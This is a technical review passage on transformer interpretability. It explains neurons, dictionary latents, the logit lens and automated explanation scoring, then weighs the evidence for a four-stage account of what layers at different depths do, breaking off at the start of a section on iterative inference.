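# Do stages of inference explain why some transformer layers are easier to interpret than others?

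## Neurons, dictionary latents and how their explanations are scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost every current model is a transformer, which passes each token through a stack of layers. The layers have the same design but different learned weights. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is small and open, has twelve layers; larger models have several dozen.

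Nobody programs these layers by hand, so nobody knows in advance what each part does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. One of its main methods is to collect the text on which a part is active, describe in a sentence what that text has in common, and check the description against new text. A person can do this for a few dozen parts, but a single layer has thousands. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write and check the descriptions. The check produces a score, which varies with the depth of the layer.

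### The residual stream and the parts that add to it

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, and every layer then adds to that vector without replacing it. The running vector is the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps for layer $l$ and position $t$ as

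$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads. (In Pythia, a family of open research models, attention and MLP both start from $x_{\text{pre}}$, but the model still adds their outputs.) The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum: the token's starting vector plus the output of every head and every MLP so far.

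After the last layer the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of logits, one raw score per token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)\big)$$

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the MLP as

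$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the normalised stream and $\sigma$ is a function that lets large positive values through and flattens negative ones to nearly zero. Neuron $j$ owns one row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The row holds its input weights: the neuron fires when the stream points in roughly that direction. The column holds its output weights, which the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the stream.

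Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding, $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, shows approximately which logits the neuron raises and lowers. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that raises the logits of years (whole numbers between 1700 and 2050) and another that lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. They call the first a prediction neuron and the second a suppression neuron.

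Many newer models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that such a neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is roughly the product of two matches, $\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$, where Swish is another function that flattens negative values. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so one neuron may add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others. A one-sentence explanation may therefore have to cover two opposite behaviours.

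### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are awkward things to explain, because many of them fire in contexts that have nothing to do with each other. The usual account of this is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the language model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define its encoder and decoder as

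$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $a$ in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few nonzero, or active, entries. Training rewards close reconstruction and keeps the number of active entries low. Each entry of $a$ is a dictionary latent. One dictionary for a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B has 131,000 latents, about 51 of which are active on an average token.

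Like a neuron, a latent has an input side and an output side. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it activates, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes. "Unit" means either a neuron or a latent where the difference does not matter.

A transcoder looks almost the same on paper, but it has a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the output of that MLP:

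$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Dunefsky and colleagues train the transcoder to minimise $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $z$ is the vector of latent activations and the second term penalises having many latents active at once. A transcoder thus breaks up a step of the model's computation, rather than a state of the model as an autoencoder does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses one transcoder per layer, each with 163,840 latents. To compare how readable the latents are, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random ones from each kind of dictionary at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents, too small a difference to favour either kind.

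Comparisons across depth depend on where researchers attach the dictionary. An autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 20 covers the sum of what all the layers up to that point have written. A transcoder at layer 20, or an autoencoder on that layer's MLP output, covers only that layer's contribution.

### The logit lens

Because each layer only adds to the stream, it is possible to stop halfway and decode what is there. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it by writing the final logits as a function of the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and of the updates $F$ that the remaining layers will add:

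$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big)$$

Setting the sum to zero leaves

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The lens ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely the model would be to predict it next if the later layers added nothing to the hidden state.

Later layers do add something, which limits what the ranking can show. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear later. Information the model depends on may also never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens is also unreliable on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that for two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often just the current input token. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a correction $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ to the state before decoding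 it. They train this correction separately for each layer to match the model's final output.

The same formula works on a single unit. Arad and colleagues replace the hidden state with the latent's decoder column, $W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{dec}}^{i})$, and for a neuron one would use $w_{\text{out}}$. The result is a list of the tokens whose logits the unit raises or lowers, rather than a prediction. This assumes that the unit's contribution reaches the end of the model unchanged, which is a safer assumption for a unit near the last layer than for one with twenty layers after it.

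### Writing an explanation

Automated explanation of language-model neurons grew rapidly from 2023, when a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes that method and Delphi, a pipeline from the research group EleutherAI, as the two dominant current methods, and reports that Delphi costs about 1/150 as much.

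*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the EleutherAI version. The researchers pass 10 million tokens of web text through the model in batches of 256 and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it fires, highlight the active tokens, and note the strength of each activation. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) reads the passages and writes a short explanation, for instance that the latent fires on verbs and prepositions of returning or reversal. A language model then receives the explanation and new passages, and predicts how the latent behaves on them.

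The explanation depends on which passages the explainer is given. If it gets only those with the strongest activations, it tends to write a specific explanation that fits them but misses the weaker activations. Passages from the whole range can lead to an explanation too vague to be useful. Each passage is also only 32 tokens long, so the explainer will do badly on any latent that depends on longer context, whatever that latent represents.

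### Scoring it against text

An explanation score is a number for how well the explanation predicts the unit's behaviour. The oldest kind is simulation scoring, from the OpenAI work. A model, the simulator, gets the explanation and a text and guesses the unit's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a$ and the guesses $\hat{a}$, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out over all tokens $t$ of all test sequences $s$ together:

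$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Take a latent with the explanation "words about going back" and a text of six tokens. All the activations below are invented.

| Token | True | Simulated | True minus mean (2) | Simulated minus mean (3) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
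| went | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| back | 8 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| home | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| rest | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The products add up to 56. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the true activations and 86 for the simulated ones, so the score is $56/\sqrt{48 \times 86} \approx 0.87$. The simulator's guess for "went" is too high, but this barely lowers the score. Doubling every guess would not change the score, since correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the simulator had instead put its 6 on "back" and its 10 on "home", one token too late, the products would add up to 32 and the score would fall to 0.50.

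The test text usually mixes passages on which the unit fires most strongly with passages drawn at random. Most units rarely fire on random text, so using it alone would take a great deal of text to collect enough activity to score.

Paulo and colleagues replaced the token-by-token guess with simpler yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scoring model is given a whole passage and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Results for both are commonly summarized by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating passages and on the others, so random guessing scores 0.5. Detection would not penalize the misplaced peak in the example above, because the answer for the sentence is yes either way.

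These scores measure slightly different things. Over about 600 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation scores, while detection scores had a correlation of only 0.44. So a trend over depth in one score may not appear in another.

A scorer can also do well without using the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores, crops most of its activating passages so that the strongest token is in the centre. For 500 latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Chen tested a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes if the centre token is marked. It got a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models given the explanation got 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and the few passages where the rule gives the wrong answer show no sign that the models relied on it. Still, an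 explanation score means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule that ignores the explanation on the same passages.

A low score can also mean either that the unit makes no sense or that the explainer described a sensible unit badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test that needs no written explanation. A judge sees five passages, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. On 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model, the human judges (Paulo and Belrose themselves) were right 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

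### Scoring it against the model's output

Simulation, detection and fuzzing give input-side scores, which measure how well an explanation predicts which text activates the unit. They don't measure the unit's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Its function might be to make the next word start with a capital letter or to keep count of sentences, and the same text would activate it in either case.

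The OpenAI team had a partial check on this called ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's guesses and measures how much the model's output changes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability* course notes). This weights errors by how much they matter to the model, but the explanation being tested is still a description of inputs. The procedure also took so much compute that the team mostly used correlation instead.

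An output-side score directly tests whether a description matches a unit's effect on what the model writes. Researchers usually do this by steering, which means forcing the unit's activation to a high value while the model writes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) start the model on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and steer at four strengths, which gives twelve short texts. They do the same with two other units chosen at random. A judge model then reads the description and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Steering too weakly changes nothing and steering too strongly produces gibberish, so they set the strength by how far it moves the model's next-token probabilities.

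The two kinds of score can differ for the same unit. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model write words related to reputation. This effect is easy to name, but the text that activates the latent has no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6, not far above chance. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so the latent's relative depth (its layer's position as a fraction of the number of layers) is about three quarters.

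### The question of depth

In its summary of the 2023 work, OpenAI noted that the technique did poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. An interpretability gradient is a change in explanation scores from layer to layer. Scores may rise, fall or peak in the middle layers, and the pattern may differ between neurons and latents.

Explanation scores may differ between layers because the layers do different jobs. Researchers who study what layers do, mostly without reference to explanation scores, have proposed four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. A unit that fires on the last piece of a split word should be easy to describe from the surrounding text, while a unit that trims an overconfident prediction should be hard to describe. But scores can also change with the kind of dictionary, the sample of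 passages and whether the test examines the unit's input or output side, and none of these explanations requires stages.

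## The four-stage account of depth and its evidence

The four-stage account came from an attempt to build language models whose neurons people could interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gave the MLP a new activation function, $\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$. It preserves a strong activation that stands alone and shrinks activity spread over many neurons, which should leave fewer neurons with several unrelated meanings. The team examined neurons in models of 16 to 64 layers and found different kinds at different depths.

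Many early neurons respond to words that the tokenizer has split. One fires on "ing" when the previous token is "Trend". Three others fire on the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans text. The middle layers contain neurons that respond to more abstract features, such as one that fires on numbers only if they count people. Some neurons near the end help turn words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by piece. Elhage and colleagues wrote that early layers "de-tokenize" and late layers "re-tokenize".

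These were selected examples, and Elhage and colleagues called the whole picture very preliminary. The examples also came from models with an unusual activation function. In transformers with an ordinary one, the same team had made almost no progress interpreting early MLP neurons despite considerable effort.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) turned this sketch into a claim about whole layers of ordinary models. They kept detokenization as the first stage and divided the rest of the model into three more stages.

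| Stage | Claimed job | Rough position | Main signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | First few layers | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage if the first layer is missing |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the context | Up to about halfway | Probes improve; the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | From about halfway | Prediction neurons appear; the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
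| Residual sharpening | Clear away leftover features and adjust the distribution | Last few layers | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs are largest |

The claim has become more modest since June 2024. The first version proposed "four universal stages" and called the scheme a framework. It used eight models, and eleven for some measurements. A revision in June 2025 covers sixteen models, including small ones from the newer Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. It adds probes and a comparison of layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. In its abstract for the NeurIPS conference later that year, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* offers "a hypothesis", no longer calls the stages universal, and renames the last one residual calibration.

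### Deleting and swapping layers

The account started from an experiment in which Lad and colleagues deleted one layer or swapped one pair of neighbouring layers at a time, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Layer deletion, or zero ablation, replaces everything a layer's attention and MLP would add to the residual stream with zero, so the next layer receives the stream unchanged. A swap reverses the order of two neighbouring layers, so a five-layer model might run in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The researchers ran each altered model on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared its predictions with those of the intact model.

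They used three measures. The first is the share of tokens for which the altered model's top guess is the same as before. The second is the entropy of the prediction,

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is confident. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two predictions $p$ and $q$,

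$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

which is zero if they are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $p$ favours. A confident prediction of the wrong token has low entropy but a high divergence from the right one.

Without any retraining, the altered models made the same top prediction as the intact model 72–95% of the time, whether or not that prediction was correct. Models with more layers agreed more often. The effect varied greatly between layers. Deleting or moving the first layer severely disrupts the model's predictions, spreading probability over a great many tokens, while doing the same to a middle layer does little harm. Swapping two middle layers does less harm than deleting one, which suggests that neighbouring layers can do at least some of their work in either order.

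The evidence on the last layer is mixed. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers does about as much damage as an intervention on the first. The same swap leaves GPT-2 models' predictions mostly unchanged. Lad and colleagues nevertheless write later in their paper that removing or moving the final layer breaks the model, without limiting this claim to Pythia. In an earlier test, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial, since deleting any other hardly raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They cited a similar finding that the first layer is exceptionally important in image networks with residual connections. The first layer's special role is therefore well established, but whether the last layer is also special may depend on the model family.

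GPT-2 is generally more robust than Pythia, for at least two possible reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. A single layer is also a smaller share of a GPT-2 model. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, while Pythia 1.4B has about as many parameters in 24. Lad and colleagues could not separate these causes.

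A serious objection to measuring a layer's importance by deleting it is that deletion also gives the next layer a residual stream unlike those it received in training. Suppose that a layer adds nearly the same vector to every token. That vector carries no information about the text, but the later layers were trained with it present, so removing it may badly disrupt them. Mean ablation, which Belrose and colleagues proposed, avoids this by replacing the layer's output with its average instead of zero. Lad and colleagues chose zeros to keep the deletions consistent with the swaps. They accept that a model without its first layer is off distribution, meaning that its later layers receive unfamiliar inputs.

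*SHIFT-LLM* (2026) describes a repair for pruned models, which have had layers removed to reduce the compute they need. Where a layer is missing, the repair applies an affine correction (a linear map plus a constant) to each token's state. It works best when the pruning method has picked layers whose contribution is easy to approximate. When the researchers removed layers at random, the correction lowered average accuracy from 38.22% to 36.07%. Deleting some layers therefore causes mostly a simple shift, while other layers do something that no fixed correction of this kind can replace. The size of the damage does not show which kind of layer was deleted. The severe damage from removing the first layer is thus weak evidence for detokenization in particular, since removing any stage that every later layer depends on would cause it.

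Deletion also doesn't show where feature engineering ends and prediction ensembling begins, because it leaves a long middle in which all the layers look much alike. Swaps are more informative here. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared a swapped component's output with its output in its usual place and with the output of the component it had replaced. In the region they assign to feature engineering, an MLP moved one place earlier produces output closer to its predecessor's than to its own usual output. From around the halfway point, an MLP's output stays much the same after a swap and has little in common with its neighbours' output. This is what one would expect if the early MLPs refine the same features in turn and the later ones have separate tasks. The attention heads don't show one common pattern, since their outputs in the second half become less alike in Pythia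 and more alike in GPT-2.

### Detokenization

If early layers join the pieces of words, their attention should go mostly to nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues added up each layer's attention to the previous five tokens and found that the total was higher in the early layers. In the first few layers, the vectors that attention adds to the stream are also large compared with those the MLP adds.

Lad and colleagues then looked for attention heads that join subwords. They built two sets of 16-token sequences, and in one set the last four tokens form a single word. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 attends from the last token of such a word back to its first token, but shows no such pattern in the other set. They call these heads "subjoiner" heads, a name from earlier work, and report that they are more common in the first half of the model. This shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much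 of the early layers' computation consists of joining subwords.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found more systematic evidence in the weights of GPT-2 small, without running the model on any text. An attention head gives each earlier position $j$ a score that determines how much the current position $i$ draws on it. In the first layer, the state at each position is simply the token's embedding $e$ plus a learned vector $p$ for the position, divided by a normalising factor $\sigma$. The score therefore splits into six terms:

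$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ and $b$ come from the weights and biases of the head. The first term, $e_i W e_j^\top$, measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for each token against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, then checked whether high-affinity pairs often occur next to each other in web text.

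Some heads have a higher affinity for frequent token pairs than for rare ones. When the current token is "iens", head 7 has the highest affinity for "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". When it is "Jackson", the highest affinities are for "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Averaged over the vocabulary, head 7 separates frequent pairs from rare ones with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other eleven heads range from 0.81 down to 0.29. Head 1 scores 0.40 because it mostly attends to copies of the current token.

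The position-only terms favour positions close to the current one. As a check, Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on real text and found that head 7 attended mostly to the tokens nearest the current one. So the first attention layer of GPT-2 tends to attend to tokens that are close to the current one and likely to belong with it, as the detokenization hypothesis requires.

The analysis covers one layer of a twelve-layer model and relies on GPT-2's learned position vectors and bias terms, which newer models such as Llama 3 don't have. Kamoda and colleagues also leave an important part of the mechanism to future work. A model should combine neighbouring tokens only when they form a unit, so something has to switch off the preference for neighbours when a word is a single token.

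Their result contradicts a claim in the 2025 revision of Lad and colleagues' paper, that the first layer depends only on the current token. The paper uses this claim to argue that the first layer is an extension of the embedding and that detokenization begins just after that layer. The first version made the claim only about the first MLP, and especially about Pythia. That is correct for Pythia, whose first MLP runs alongside attention and cannot use its output. But the first layer also includes attention, which uses earlier tokens in Pythia as in any transformer. In GPT-2 the MLP comes after attention, so it depends on earlier tokens too. The paper's attention measurements also show the earliest layers attending to nearby tokens. Detokenization therefore starts in the first layer, at least in GPT-2.

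### Feature engineering

In the second stage, the model is supposed to build a representation of what the text is about without yet predicting a specific next token. To support this, Lad and colleagues need to show that these layers accumulate useful information but improve the next-token prediction only a little.

Lad and colleagues use probes to study the accumulation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the states of one layer to find out whether it can read some piece of information from them. The 2025 revision applies probes to the word-in-context task, which is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In all the model families and sizes tested, accuracy rises gradually through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then declines. Lad and colleagues also cite model-editing studies that place the recall of facts in the MLPs of these middle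 layers, and work in which steering a model's sentiment was most effective there.

The paper tracks the model's prediction by applying the logit lens after every layer. Through the first half of the model, the entropy of the intermediate prediction stays high, and its KL divergence from the final prediction hardly falls. The 2025 revision at one point describes this early divergence as low, which contradicts both the figures and the argument. Since the divergence measures how far the intermediate prediction is from the final one, a low value in the early layers would mean that the model had almost finished its prediction before it began to build features.

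The logit lens may cause part of that early distance. Most of the evidence for the view that layers refine a prediction gradually comes from the tuned lens, which corrects for this.

The probe results are also limited, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and a gradual rise in accuracy does not mark the beginning of a stage. The decline in accuracy after the middle layers is more interesting, because a word's meaning should remain about as easy to read if later layers only added information about the text. It becomes harder to read, so those layers must be adding something that obscures or replaces it.

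### Prediction ensembling

From about halfway, according to Lad and colleagues, the model converts its features into candidates for the next token. The evidence here is more specific than for the earlier stages, because there is a rule for identifying the neurons that would do this. The rule comes from Gurnee and colleagues' study of GPT-2. It starts from the list of the neuron's effects on the logits, $z = W_U w_{\text{out}}$, and describes the shape of that list with two statistics:

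$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v\left(\frac{z_v-\mu}{s}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v\left(\frac{z_v-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\mu$ is the mean of the list and $s$ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high if a few tokens stand far apart from the rest. Skew is positive if those tokens are mostly above the mean and negative if they are mostly below it. A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew.

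The figures below are for invented neurons in a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

| Effect on the logits | Skew | Kurtosis | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1, leaves the rest | 9.8 | 98 | Prediction neuron |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1, leaves the rest | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression neuron |
| Raises 5 tokens by 1 and lowers 5 others by 1 | 0 | 100 | Neither |
| Changes all tokens slightly, in a bell curve | 0 | 3 | Neither |

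The third neuron's effect is as specific as those of the first two, but it belongs to neither class because its increases and decreases cancel in the skew. The rule also doesn't account for when a neuron fires or how strongly. In Llama and Qwen, a gated neuron that counts as a prediction neuron by its weights could raise certain logits when its activation is positive and lower them when it is negative.

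In eleven GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models (Phi is a family of small models from Microsoft), prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint, become more common with depth, peak at about 85% of the way through and then decline. In GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, the peak would be around the tenth. The KL divergence from the final prediction starts to fall steeply at about the depth where these neurons start to become more common. Models with more prediction neurons also tend to approach their final prediction more steeply. GPT-2 and Phi exceed Pythia on both measures, and Phi-1 is below the other Phi models on both. This evidence is correlational, however, and attention or the many unclassified neurons in the same layers could cause some of the fall in KL divergence.

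Most neurons are neither prediction neurons nor suppression neurons. In the Phi models, almost 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. These densities are five to eight times lower in GPT-2 and three to seven times lower in Pythia. A random sample of neurons from a late GPT-2 layer would therefore contain few of the neurons that define the layer's stage. If explanation scores in such a layer are unusual on average, these neurons are unlikely to be the whole reason.

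The word "ensembling" also implies that many components each predict the next token and their predictions are combined, so losing one component changes little. Lad and colleagues cite models' robustness to layer deletion as support. But models are also robust to deleting second-stage layers, which are not supposed to be predicting the next token.

Lad and colleagues tested for the voting more directly in a small experiment with the ending "-ing". They used passages with 24 tokens of context, and in half of the passages the next token was "ing". They trained probes to predict whether "ing" would follow from the activations of the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons (their examples are from GPT-2 XL). They trained one probe for each neuron and others for groups of the most accurate neurons. Every group did better than any single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression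 neurons, which were about as accurate as the model. Groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better than the model.

Neither comparison is a very demanding test. A probe on several neurons, including the best one, has all the information available to a probe on the best neuron alone, and more. It should do better even if the neurons only duplicate each other with a little independent noise. The comparison with the model is uneven because the model has to predict one token from its entire vocabulary, while the probe only has to detect "ing". The experiment does show that many neurons carry information about the same upcoming token. It doesn't show whether the model combines them as votes, which would have to be tested by changing the neurons' activations and measuring the effect on the output.

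### Residual sharpening

About 90% of the way through the layers, prediction neurons are becoming rarer, but the intermediate prediction continues to approach the final one, in some Pythia models faster than before. Lad and colleagues therefore suspect that suppression neurons take over. Suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of all the models they examined, where they outnumber prediction neurons. They may delete features that are no longer needed, rule out tokens that cannot come next, or adjust how confident the prediction is.

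The final layers also appear to make large changes. In all sixteen models, the length of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream grows with depth and peaks shortly before the output. This is limited evidence, because the stream may itself be much longer by then, in which case a large addition need not change its direction much.

"Sharpening" implies that the distribution narrows and its entropy falls. In some Pythia models, however, the entropy of the intermediate prediction rises in the last layers. A suppression neuron sharpens the distribution if it lowers the logits of unlikely tokens, and flattens it if it lowers the logit of the most likely token. The newer name, residual calibration, covers both cases but makes the stage harder to test, since a rise and a fall in entropy now both count as examples of it.

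In the 2025 revision, Lad and colleagues also run a block of three or five consecutive layers twice and record the entropy of the output for each starting depth, in all five model families. If the last layers only sharpened the output distribution, repeating them should lower the entropy further, while repeating the middle layers should not consistently do so. This test has the same weakness as deleting layers, because training does not prepare a block to receive a stream to which it has already added its output.

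In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that models adjust their confidence in late layers. They studied several open models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and found what they call a confidence correction phase, in which the upper layers keep adjusting a model's confidence after it has become certain of an answer. They also found a low-dimensional direction in the residual stream that is tied to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. Perturbing the stream along that direction improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

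This supports the newer name for the last stage. It fits less well with a separate stage, because Joshi and colleagues conclude that calibration develops throughout the network. Choosing among a few lettered answers is also a much narrower task than predicting ordinary text, so the phase they found may not occur in most cases when a model generates text.

The balance shifts from attention towards the MLP with depth in all the models except GPT-2, where attention becomes more important again in the final layers. Lad and colleagues speculate that this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which forces its input and output spaces to be similar. This difference, together with GPT-2's robustness to swapping its last two layers, suggests that the final stage varies more between model families than the middle of the model does.

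### Fuzzy boundaries and average tokens

Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between the stages are fuzzy and that more than one stage can be under way at the same depth. They also caution that the stages are aggregate patterns, so the model may process particular kinds of tokens differently, for example when it recalls a fact about a person. Averaging over a million tokens can hide such differences.

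Of the boundaries between stages, the one near the midpoint has the best support. The swaps, the word-in-context probe, the fall in divergence and the first prediction neurons all indicate a change there, and these results come from fairly different methods. The evidence for the start of the last stage is mostly counts of two kinds of neuron. The boundary between detokenization and feature engineering is the least clear, because attention gradually becomes less local and subword-joining heads occur throughout the first half of the model.

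It is also unclear how far the account extends to larger models. None of the sixteen models has more than 6.9 billion parameters, and the main deletion and swap results still cover only GPT-2 and Pythia.

An explanation score, in contrast, applies to a single neuron or dictionary latent. Lad and colleagues did not use sparse autoencoders, but they suggest that future work could use them to look for evidence for or against the stages. Their results describe what a layer does on average, and a single layer may contain both a subword detector and a neuron that lowers the logits of years. Connecting the stages to explanation scores would require knowing how many units in a layer perform the function of its stage, and whether those are the units whose scores differ from the scores in other layers.

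## The view that layers refine a prediction gradually, without stages

The iterative inference view is an older alternative to the four-stage account. On this view, every layer does the same kind of work, making a small change to the residual stream that improves the prediction of the next token. Early and late layers differ only in how good the prediction already is when it reaches them. Belrose and colleagues, who designed the tuned lens around this view, describe each layer as "performing an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token".

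Supporters of stages think that layers differ in kind. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, describes layers as having distinct behaviours that "change sharply in depth". If that is right, explanation scores may also change sharply at certain layers, whereas gradual refinement should make them change smoothly with depth.

### Small steps towards a lower loss

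The argument for iterative inference comes from image networks. In 2017, Jastrzębski and colleagues argued that residual connections encourage it, and Belrose and colleagues applied the argument to transformers. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) that results from applying the final classifier directly to a state $h$. Layer $j$ adds $F_j(h_j)$ to the state. If the addition is small, it changes the loss by approximately its inner product with the gradient, so adding up the changes from layer $i$ to the last layer gives

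$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L} \left\langle F_j(h_j),\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \right\rangle$$

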